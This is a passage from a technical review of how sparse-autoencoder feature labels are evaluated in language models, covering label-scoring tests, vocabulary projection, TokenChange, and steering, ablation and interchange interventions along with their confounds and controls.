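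A wider sample can also produce a worse label. Another feature was mostly about food and leftovers, and the label written from its top passages described this and scored .89. Given the wider sample, the explainer missed this pattern and wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored .54. Neither way of sampling is always better, but a test has to include weak activations to detect the difference. If both the explainer and the test use only top passages, a label that fails on most of the feature's activations can still get an excellent score.

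### Scores that don't come from the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if the label produced it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked this on 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on the Neuronpedia website. The program that built the test items had marked an average of about 1.9 tokens in each positive example and 3.6 in each negative one. A rule that was given the number of marks in the negatives and only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of .969, compared with .838 for the language models that were given the labels.

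This doesn't mean the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that positives and negatives had matching marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only .001. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features were wrong. The finding limits what one can conclude from the level of a score. An accuracy of .84 on these items is weaker support for a label than it seems, because a program could do better without any label.

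Simulation scores have a similar weakness, because the test mixes top-activating passages with random ones. Chen considered a predictor that uses only each passage's average activation. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, it scored .288 on average, compared with .160 for GPT-4's simulator. A label can deserve credit for distinguishing the right passages, but a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from that and how much from identifying the right tokens within them.

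Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a label. The score should beat every simple rule that ignores the label, and it should lose this advantage when the researcher swaps in a label from another feature. The second condition is a version of Campbell and Fiske's discriminant requirement, since a method that gives high scores to the wrong labels isn't measuring whether labels are right. Simulation scores from a commercial model met the second condition on passages cut at random positions, averaging .331 with the real labels and .013 with shuffled ones.

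A feature's score can also be unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scored features repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time, and measured the consistency of their scores with an intraclass correlation. This correlation is close to 1 if differences between features account for nearly all the variation in scores, and close to 0 if they account for almost none. Values below .50 are conventionally considered poor. With a new draw of example passages, the correlation was .18 for detection and .35 for fuzzing in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and .07 and .16 in the larger Apertus-8B. For simulation, it was about zero in both models.

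If .18 is the reliability of a detection score, the ceiling formula implies that the score can't correlate above √.18, or about .42, with anything else, including a perfect measure of the feature's effect on outputs. A weak relation between an input score and an output score may therefore partly reflect noise in the input score. But the ceiling assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of .73 between fuzzing and detection, much higher than these reliabilities would allow. They used different models, but it probably also matters that both tests scored the same 800 labels. An unlucky draw that leads to a poor label would lower both scores, so some of the agreement between them would be shared error.

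### Scoring the feature without a label

A label may score low either because it is bad or because the feature has no clear pattern for any label to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose testing the feature directly. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, whether or not the person can put the pattern into words.

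Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection. A judge sees five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2, and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the activating passages came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored high and low on largely the same features, with a correlation of .83 between its scores and theirs. A faster version replaces the judge with a small model that turns passages into vectors, and checks whether the vectors for the activating passages are close together.

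Fuzzing scores, which depend on labels, had a correlation of .77 with the human intruder scores for the same features, although the intruder task involves no label. Squaring this gives .59, so more than half the variation in fuzzing scores overlaps with how recognisable the feature is. Features with a clear pattern probably get better labels, but a high fuzzing score seems to be better evidence that a feature is easy to describe than that its particular label is the best description. Detection scores, which also depend on labels, overlapped much less with the intruder scores, with a correlation of .48.

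Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature has the same meaning at every activation strength. In this version, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. When four passages were among the strongest examples and one was weak, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If most features only detected whether one concept was present, this figure should have been close to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. One short label for the whole range is therefore often an approximation.

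Label-free scores can't replace tests of labels, because people who monitor or steer a model still need words for what they are looking at. These scores are most useful alongside a label score. If judges find the intruder easily but the label scores badly, the label is probably the problem and worth rewriting. If both scores are low, a new label is unlikely to help.

### Feature sensitivity

Intruder detection starts from passages that activate the feature, so it can't measure how much similar text the feature misses. Someone who uses a "harmful requests" feature to monitor a model needs to know this, because even if the feature activates only on harmful requests, it may stay at zero on many of them.

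In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how likely a feature is to activate on text similar to its activating examples. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 of these examples, including the ten that activate the feature most strongly, and have it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The prompt doesn't include the feature's label. In early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

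Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least .9 on a standard label test, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. Most features with good labels therefore passed. But they had excluded about four fifths of their original sample, including rarely active features and features that depended on longer passages, and the excluded features may well be less reliable.

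When the new texts failed to activate a feature, the cause seems to have been the feature itself rather than bad imitation of its real examples. Human judges compared the new texts with the real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, almost the same as the 83% for texts that did activate it.

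One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. A "mathematics" feature may not activate on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature does. Absorption may partly explain why larger SAEs have lower sensitivity. The average was .92 to .94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and .85 to .87 in those with a million. In larger SAEs, it is therefore less safe to assume that a feature activates on everything its label describes.

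### Practice in 2026

Some form of detection is now the most common test, though the details vary with the feature. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) studies features that have one activation per 128-token passage, so its judge reads eight complete passages and selects those that fit the label. Correlation with predicted activations is also still used. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses it both to score labels and to improve them. The system splits a neuron's top-activating text into groups, about two to five per neuron on average, then writes a label for each group and revises it several times based on its score. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score from .453 to .508. Allowing several labels suits neurons that respond to unrelated things, but the labels describe only strongly activating text.

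*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels in a way that avoids several known problems. It takes the passages for writing labels and the passages for testing them from separate articles. The test includes up to 50 passages that activate the feature, drawn from all four quarters of its activation range, and 50 random passages that don't. It also includes up to 50 passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Two language models from different companies each write labels and test the other's, which reduces the risk that a model scores labels higher for matching its own phrasing.

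Even a careful score doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool that shows researchers labels from three language models alongside the results of three scoring methods. The researchers sort a small number of features by hand according to what went wrong, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest of the 16,384. For example, a label may have missed a spelling pattern or a topic, or the feature may be active on text with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the labels as a sign of reliability but acknowledge that language models can share biases.

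Tests with human experts are rare and usually small. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a medical search system and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and in all three errors they failed to predict that the feature would be active. The researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result supports the best labels but provides little evidence about the others.

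## Reading a feature's effect from its weights

Tests on a feature's inputs don't establish whether its label correctly describes its effect on outputs. The easiest way to get evidence about that effect is to calculate from the model's weights which tokens the feature's decoder direction directly promotes or suppresses. This calculation requires no text.

### Vocabulary projection

Researchers call this calculation vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. The second name comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied the output matrix to a model's residual stream partway through the layers. For a feature, the decoder direction takes the place of the residual stream. Let $\mathbf{u}_v$ be the column of the output matrix that belongs to token $v$. The score of that token for feature $i$ is

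$$w_{i,v} = \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

where norm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before the output matrix. Suppose that the decoder direction has only two entries, (3, 4), and that norm simply divides a vector by its length. The length is 5, so the normalised direction is (0.6, 0.8). With a vocabulary of four tokens and invented output columns, the scores are:

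| Token | Output column | Score |
|---|---|---|
| war | (2, 4) | 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4 |
| battle | (3, 2) | 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 |
| recipe | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| peace | (−2, −1) | −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0 |

This feature promotes "war" most, suppresses "peace" and hardly affects "recipe". A real vocabulary can have more than 200,000 tokens, so researchers look only at the two ends of the list. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a feature with "Food" and "food" near the top, which researchers would interpret as a food feature.

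Gur-Arieh and colleagues automated this last step with a method called VocabProj. They gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the label. They estimate that projecting every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes less than a hundredth of the computation that MaxAct needs, even when MaxAct uses only Neuronpedia's small sample of text. But they did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones, so a feature labeled "war" could make that word less likely. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to ignore noise and find a common theme, which may produce a tidy label for a list that has no theme.

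Many lists aren't coherent. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors into which the model first converts tokens), and if a few tokens scored much higher than the rest. On average, about a quarter of the SAE features in two Gemma 2 models passed. This figure depends heavily on the thresholds. In the smaller model, it ranged from 10% with strict thresholds to 50% with loose ones. The pattern across layers varied less with the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last. In Gemma 2, the share was high in the first and last layers and lower in between.

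Liu and Deng also tested whether coherent lists correspond to real effects. They removed features with coherent lists one at a time, each on the passage where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of its top projected token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. When they removed a feature that had no coherent list but had a decoder direction of similar size and was active at the same token, the median change was at most 0.13. A feature with a coherent list therefore usually affects its top token. This was an easy comparison, though, because the second feature had no particular connection to the token whose logit they measured. They also measured only the size of the change, not whether the feature raised or lowered the logit.

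### Direct logit attribution

A projection is the same for every prompt, since it uses only the weights. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a logit on one particular prompt, so it also needs the feature's activation there. If $\sigma$ is the number by which the model divides the whole residual stream at that token, the direct contribution to the logit of token $v$ is

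$$\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_v}{\sigma}$$

In the toy case, suppose the activation is 2 and $\sigma$ is 20. For "war", the product of decoder direction and output column is 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 22, so the feature adds 2 × 22 / 20 = 2.2 to the logit. It adds only 0.1 to the logit of "recipe". The difference of 2.1 multiplies the odds of "war" against "recipe" by $e^{2.1}$, or about 8. If the activation were twice as high and $\sigma$ stayed the same, the feature would multiply the odds by about 67, and if the feature were inactive, it would add nothing to either logit.

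The activation and $\sigma$ change the size of the contributions but not the order of the tokens. Researchers need the attribution to tell whether the feature mattered on a prompt, because the projection gives the same list even when the feature is inactive. But the attribution adds no information about which tokens the feature favours, and any error in the projected list also affects the attribution.

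### The layers in between

Both calculations apply the output matrix directly to the feature's decoder direction. This assumes that the layers in between leave the vector unchanged, as *U-Space* (2026) points out about the logit lens. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain, but much weaker near the beginning, where many later layers can still change the feature's contribution.

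Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top five projected tokens are all versions of the word "primary". When they raised the feature's activation very high, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". The word "primary" also activated the feature, and 82% of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among its top 20 projected tokens.

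The projection was meant to show the feature's effect but showed its input, probably because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. An early feature that detects "primary" can have a decoder direction close to that word's embedding, so the projection gives "primary" a high score. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices for the two steps, and its early features rarely had coherent lists. Liu and Deng found that many of those features had encoder vectors that matched the input embeddings of particular tokens. A coherent list from an early layer of Gemma 2 is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the feature's effect on outputs.

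Later layers can also remove what earlier layers add. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) examines an attention head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. This head's output stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together removed about 90% of it. On a sentence about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution credited the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the attributed amount barely changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. The researchers picked words that matched the head's output, so their examples don't show how common the problem is, but nothing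 in the calculation prevents the same error with an SAE feature.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the missing layers with an estimate of their average effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final residual stream at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix $J_\ell$. Applied to a feature, the score of token $v$ becomes

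$$\mathbf{u}_v \cdot (J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

This can reverse the result of the simple projection. If the later layers in the toy case flipped the sign of the second entry on average, (3, 4) would become (3, −4). The scores would be 5 for "recipe", 1 for "battle", −2 for "peace" and −10 for "war", so "war" would go from the most promoted token to the most suppressed.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) already uses this kind of ranking to describe directions in a model. But the Jacobian lens doesn't solve the problem of early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found its results noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Its results also depend on the text used to calculate the average. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues calculated one lens for Ministral-3-8B from English text and another from Chinese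 text. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses from different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts.

An average can also hide differences between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats this variation as a distinct property of features. For a single prompt, researchers can use that prompt's derivatives instead of the average, as Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) do in *Circuit Insights*. This method includes paths through later layers but treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it misses any effect the feature has by changing where the model attends.

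### Effects that a list of tokens can't describe

Even if the logits were calculated perfectly, some effects would be hard to recognise from a list of tokens. The word "bug" has one column in the output matrix for both insects and software errors, so its score doesn't show which meaning the feature promotes. He et al. also note the opposite problem, that synonyms and translations have separate columns. A list can look like unrelated words when the feature promotes a single idea in several languages.

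Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as those for a token's position in the text. Other features mainly affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights and removed them one at a time. In the typical comparison, removing one changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a control feature with a decoder direction of similar size. Such a feature can matter a great deal to the output without promoting any recognisable group of tokens, so an incoherent token list is poor evidence that a feature has no function.

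Projection also involves no experiment. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the weights to derive a set of tokens that should activate a feature and a set that the feature should promote. They run the model on the first set and keep only the tokens that do activate the feature. They don't check the second set this way, and they describe it as possibly noisy and treat it as optional. Checking it would require changing the feature and measuring the logits.

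### TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this in their second method, TokenChange. They run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and record the logits at every position. They then run it again with the feature's activation set to a high value $m$. The score of token $v$ is its average change over all $N$ positions:

$$\Delta_{i,v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,t}\Big(\mathrm{logit}_v(p,t \mid f_i = m) - \mathrm{logit}_v(p,t)\Big)$$

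Here $p$ is the prompt, $t$ is the position in it, and $N$ is 32 × 32 = 1,024. The explainer then writes a label from the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking. Labels from VocabProj and TokenChange usually describe steered text better than MaxAct labels do, but are generally worse at describing what activates the feature.

VocabProj correctly calculates the direct part of a feature's effect, up to a scaling factor, so the term "correlative" is slightly misleading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it because the method doesn't intervene on the model. TokenChange measures the direct and indirect parts together because every later layer runs with the changed activation. The two methods often lead to similar labels. For example, one feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B had the MaxAct label "References to political events and milestones", while VocabProj and TokenChange both produced labels about periods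 of time, such as weeks and weekends. The agreement suggests that the later layers did not overturn this feature's direct effect.

TokenChange sets the feature to a high value in random text, where the feature would normally be inactive, so the result may not describe what the feature does when the model activates it. It also averages the change in logits across positions, which can hide an effect that occurs only in certain contexts. Suppose that raising a feature adds 3 to the logit of "war", but only after words such as "trade" and "bidding", and that such words occur at 10 of the 1,024 positions. The average change is then about 0.03, and a token whose logit rises by 0.1 everywhere would rank above "war". A projection avoids this problem because it uses no sample of text. Like a projection, TokenChange produces a list of tokens, so it is no better suited to positional features.

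### Activating "dead" features

Labels from the output side can also help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which seem never to activate. These make up as much as 29% of the features in some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. VocabProj and TokenChange can label them because, unlike MaxAct, neither needs passages that activate the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built about 1,600 prompts for each. A language model wrote 150 of these as sentences to fit the feature's output labels. The rest were random combinations of the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had identified, including about 400 prompts with only a start-of-text marker and one token. They counted a feature as revived if any of its prompts activated it. They revived 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the residual stream (491 features) and 9.1% of those from SAEs trained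 on MLP layers (85 features). The 62% may be too high, because the paper describes an equal split between the two types, in which case 491 would be 53% of the residual-stream features.

The experiment shows that many of these features seemed dead only because Neuronpedia's sample lacked the right input. It is weaker evidence that the output labels were correct. Of the 576 successes, 423 (73%) came from a prompt with the start marker and a single token, and only 70 (12%) from a sentence written to fit a label. With about 400 single-token attempts per feature, some may have succeeded by chance. Neuronpedia's 25,000 sequences can contain at most 25,000 different tokens in first position, about a tenth of Gemma 2's vocabulary, so most single-token prompts would not have been tested on the feature before. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, which would show how many features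 any set of short prompts could activate.

Gemma 2's shared matrix may also have helped. A token with a high projection score has an embedding close to the feature's decoder direction, and in these SAEs a feature's encoder vector points in much the same direction as its decoder vector. Adding that token to the prompt could therefore activate the feature even if the feature doesn't promote the token in the output. This might partly explain why the method worked so much better on the residual stream, which contains the token's embedding, than on MLP layers, whose outputs don't include it.

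The most convincing example is one of the revived features, in layer 23. Its VocabProj label was about gaming, players and game mechanics, and a full sentence about player agency and branching narratives activated it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised its activation on unrelated prompts, such as "I think", the model mostly wrote about games and players.

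## Testing a label by changing the feature

Intervening on a feature tests a label's claim about the feature's effect on outputs more directly than examining the feature's weights does. Different kinds of intervention test different causal claims.

### Steering, ablation and interchange

Most interventions on an SAE feature have the same form. The researcher chooses a new activation $a$ for the feature and replaces the model's vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

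$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(a - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The later layers then run on the changed vector as usual. In steering, $a$ is usually much higher than the feature's own activation, though researchers also steer in the negative direction. Zero-ablation sets $a$ to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to the feature's average over a collection of text. In an interchange intervention, $a$ is the same feature's activation on a different prompt. For a neuron, the researcher overwrites the activation directly.

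If raising the feature that promotes "war" in business contexts makes the model write about war in the middle of a recipe, the feature is sufficient for that effect, at least at that strength. Ablating it in articles about tariffs tests whether it is necessary for writing "trade war". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, measure necessity as the share of performance that the model loses. If the model writes "war" in 80% of these articles normally and in 60% without the feature, the necessity score is 1 − .60/.80 = .25. Mean-ablation also tests necessity, but it sets the feature to its average level instead of zero. For SAE features, this average is close to zero. The choice matters more for neurons, because zero may be an unusual value for them.

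An interchange intervention tests mediation, meaning whether the difference between two prompts affects the output through this feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, express the result as a fraction. Let $B_1$ be the strength of a behaviour on a prompt that produces it, $B_0$ its strength on a matched prompt that doesn't, and $B_{0\leftarrow 1}$ its strength on the second prompt after the researcher copies in the feature's activation from the first:

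$$\rho = \frac{B_{0\leftarrow 1} - B_0}{B_1 - B_0}$$

Suppose the probability of "war" is .30 after a sentence about tariffs and .02 after a matched sentence about tennis. If copying the feature's activation from the tariff sentence to the tennis sentence raises the probability after the tennis sentence to .09, the feature accounts for .07/.28, or a quarter, of the difference. Che and Li call this "installation" and copying in the opposite direction "removal". They regard installation as a better test of sufficiency than steering because the copied activation occurs on natural text.

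### Neurons as mediators of a concept

In the other half of their study of GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues treat each label as a claim that the neuron mediates a concept. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years". The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If the neuron mediates years, replacing its activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second should make the model output 2001.

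Huang and colleagues built 12 such tasks, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, concerned these concepts. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and choosing the pronoun that fits a name. For each task, they collected at least 30 words that the model handled correctly, formed 256 random pairs of prompts, and counted how often the intervention produced the expected output.

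They intervened on groups of neurons as well as single ones. Within a layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept, then changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to the whole layer. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based on activations, which put neurons first if they were active on the relevant words and inactive on other words.

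On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than the ranking by activations. The concepts passed through the neurons, since changing whole layers changed the output on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective activations accounted for 80% of the effect. But that 20% is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

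The labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered, because neurons chosen by their activations worked better. The failure of single neurons is weaker evidence against the labels, because even a perfectly labelled neuron would fail if GPT-2 XL spreads each concept over hundreds of neurons. The test also counts a neuron as a failure if it raises the logit of "2001" without making "2001" the top prediction.

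### The same test on SAE features

These results concern neurons in a model from 2019, and SAE features were supposed to be better units. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark for testing this with interchange interventions on facts about entities such as cities. If a set of features represents a city's country, copying their values from another prompt should change the country but not other attributes, such as the language. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) applied the benchmark to knowledge of countries and continents. Features from several SAEs were no better than neurons at separating the two.

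Che and Li tested two well-known features in Gemma 2 2B, one more active on names the model knows and one on names it doesn't. They reproduced an earlier finding that steering with the unknown-name feature makes the model decline to answer questions. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering raised the share it declined from 33% to 79%. They then paired 148 questions about known names with matched questions about unknown ones. The model declined 28 percentage points more often when the name was unknown, but installation accounted for only 12% of that difference for the unknown-name feature and 5% for the known-name feature. Neither result was distinguishable from zero. With 148 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one that explained most of the difference.

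Interchange can also succeed. Che and Li took 147 features that earlier researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They copied the features' values between prompts such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", using nouns that hadn't been used to choose the features. Installing the values and removing them each accounted for about .95 of the difference in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. This supports the claim that the features together carry grammatical number, but it doesn't validate any single feature's label.

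A single SAE feature can still matter, as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature does. But neither a label nor a strong steering effect is enough to show that a feature mediates the concept in its label.

### The intervention score

Huang and colleagues had to design tasks for each concept, which isn't practical for millions of features. Paulo and colleagues automated the test with an intervention score, which measures how much easier it is to guess the label after reading steered text.

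The test uses 40 real passages for each feature, each cut off at the first token that activates the feature. An explainer model receives ten of these prompts, along with the tokens whose probability rises most when the feature's activation is raised, and writes a label such as "numbers". For scoring, the model under study continues each of the other 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised.

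A second language model, the scorer, then reads each text followed by a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. Paulo and colleagues record the probability that the scorer gives to the label as that something. With $z$ for the label, $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for a steered text and $g$ for a normal one, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log p(z \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

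where $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average. If the label has a probability of .02 after a steered text and .005 after a normal one, that pair contributes log(.02/.005) = log 4, or about 1.39. Because the same label appears in both terms, a common phrase gets no advantage from being common.

A strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to describe. If the model writes "war war war" whatever the prompt, the label "war" will score very well. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same strength, which they measure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p(v)$ is the normal probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ its probability under the intervention, then

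$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the intervention is zero when the intervention changes nothing. If the intervention shifts two tokens' probabilities from .5 each to .9 and .1, the divergence is .5 × log(.5/.9) + .5 × log(.5/.1), or about 0.51. For each feature, a search procedure adjusts the increase in activation until the average divergence is within 10% of a target.

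Intervention scores should also be compared with baselines. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real SAE features scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, especially under strong interventions. They also scored higher with their own labels than with labels shuffled between features. Intervention scores were low in early layers. One feature that made the model write words about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6. Overall, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation.

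Shuffled labels are an easy comparison, like random passages in a detection test, because most of them concern an unrelated subject. A label from a feature with a similar effect would be a harder comparison. Fixing the KL divergence also doesn't keep activations realistic, because a feature with a weak effect must be increased much more to reach the same target.

### Activations outside the natural range

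Setting a feature to unrealistic activations can give misleading results, as it did for the unknown-name feature. The steering that raised refusals to answer from 33% to 79% added a vector roughly twice as long as the residual stream vector. Che and Li also set the feature to two fixed values at the last token of the name, on 400 new questions. A value around the 95th percentile of the feature's natural activations changed the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The value reached by the original steering, which was higher than any the feature took naturally, raised the share by 12 points.

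Researchers should therefore report the activations they reach and the natural range, and include at least one test within that range. If that test finds no effect, the result is more convincing when the same test can detect a known effect. Che and Li checked this with a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to the average value it has on prompts the model refuses raised refusals by 29 points.

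The effect can also change in kind as the strength increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a Gemma 2 feature whose most strongly activating passages contained disclaimers about being an AI. At a moderate negative strength, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of responses, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the text remained fluent. The test used only three prompts, and a screen of 50 features in another model found no other clear case. The result still shows why researchers should try several strengths before settling on a label.

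### Degenerate text

Strong steering often damages the text, and an automatic measure can wrongly register the damage as an effect of the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" in Qwen3-1.7B. At the highest strength, 89% of the responses were loops or random words. Almost none of the responses contained philosophical vocabulary, so someone who only counted those words might conclude that the feature suppresses philosophy when it is very active.

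Amplifying features can also damage the text while producing the words their labels predict. In one experiment, three features related to philosophy and wonder were amplified together, and philosophical words appeared in 89% of responses to requests for recipes and car instructions. A judge asked only whether the text mentioned philosophy would have approved most of these responses. But their vocabulary was only about a third as varied as in normal text, and every response either repeated a five-word sequence or used very few different words. The usual checks, which look for very short texts and words repeated many times in a row, flagged none of them.

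To catch this, researchers can compare the variety of words in steered and unsteered responses to the same prompts, count repeated phrases and read a sample. Checking how probable the text is under the unsteered model is less reliable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this measure can give repetitive text a good score and penalise a genuine change of style.

### Losing the reconstruction error

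The intervention formula above changes the original vector, so it preserves the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct (the reconstruction error). Some implementations instead change the feature inside the SAE and replace the model's vector with the SAE's output, which also removes that part.

Suppose the original vector is (3, 4), its reconstruction is (2.8, 3.5), and the feature contributes (0, 2). Removing the feature from the original vector gives (3, 2), while removing it from the reconstruction gives (2.8, 1.5). If the researcher uses the reconstruction, any change in the model's text could come from the missing (0.2, 0.5) instead of the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a null edit, which runs the whole procedure but leaves the feature's activation unchanged. If the output still changes, the procedure itself is disturbing the model.

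*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, adds the reconstruction error back in some of its tests. It does not do this in its version of RAVEL, where adding the error back often lowered the disentangling score by about .02. This may be because the error contains part of the original fact and counteracts the edit. If so, leaving the error out would make the features look more complete than they are.

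### Compensation by other features

An ablation may have no effect because other features carry the same information. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers knew was tied to it. They point out that the information may be split between several features, and that the model can also recover it from other tokens.

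When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of Qwen3's three features related to philosophy and wonder, recipes and tyre-changing instructions stayed intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 responses contained meaningless codes in place of content. The joint change was nearly twice as large as a single-feature change, but suppressing one feature with about the same total force produced such codes in only 1 of 90 responses. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the features could partly substitute for each other.

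If ablating a feature doesn't change the model's output, that is only weak evidence that the feature does nothing. Researchers can also ablate related features together, or ablate at more layers and tokens. Che and Li found that removing a refusal direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. They also use a test called downstream rescue, in which they disrupt the model at an earlier layer, restore only the feature's normal value at a later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

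Steering a feature in the wrong direction can also produce a null result. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned features to known ones without regard to sign, then steered one of them the wrong way. The output was already at its minimum of zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Steering in both directions would reveal the error.

### Lenient judges and missing controls

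A judge given the label may find signs of it in almost any text. Testing with shuffled labels exposes this problem, because a lenient judge will accept many of those too. A forced choice also guards against it. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, the judge must pick the feature's steered text from three candidates. Researchers can also compare the judge with people. Two people independently labelled 574 of Che and Li's responses, and the language model judging whether responses declined to answer had a balanced accuracy of .94 against their labels.

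Counting words avoids relying on the judge's opinion but can be just as lenient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted philosophical words, but the model had repeated some of them from questions such as "Can you feel emotions?"

Any large enough change to the residual stream will alter the text, so even an accurate judge can't tell whether the effect is specific to the feature. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an ablation with the removal of random components of the same size. For steering, the control should change the length and direction of the residual stream by about as much as the feature does. With such controls, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the meaningless codes in only 6 of 2,400 responses, compared with 7 of 72 when they suppressed the three features.

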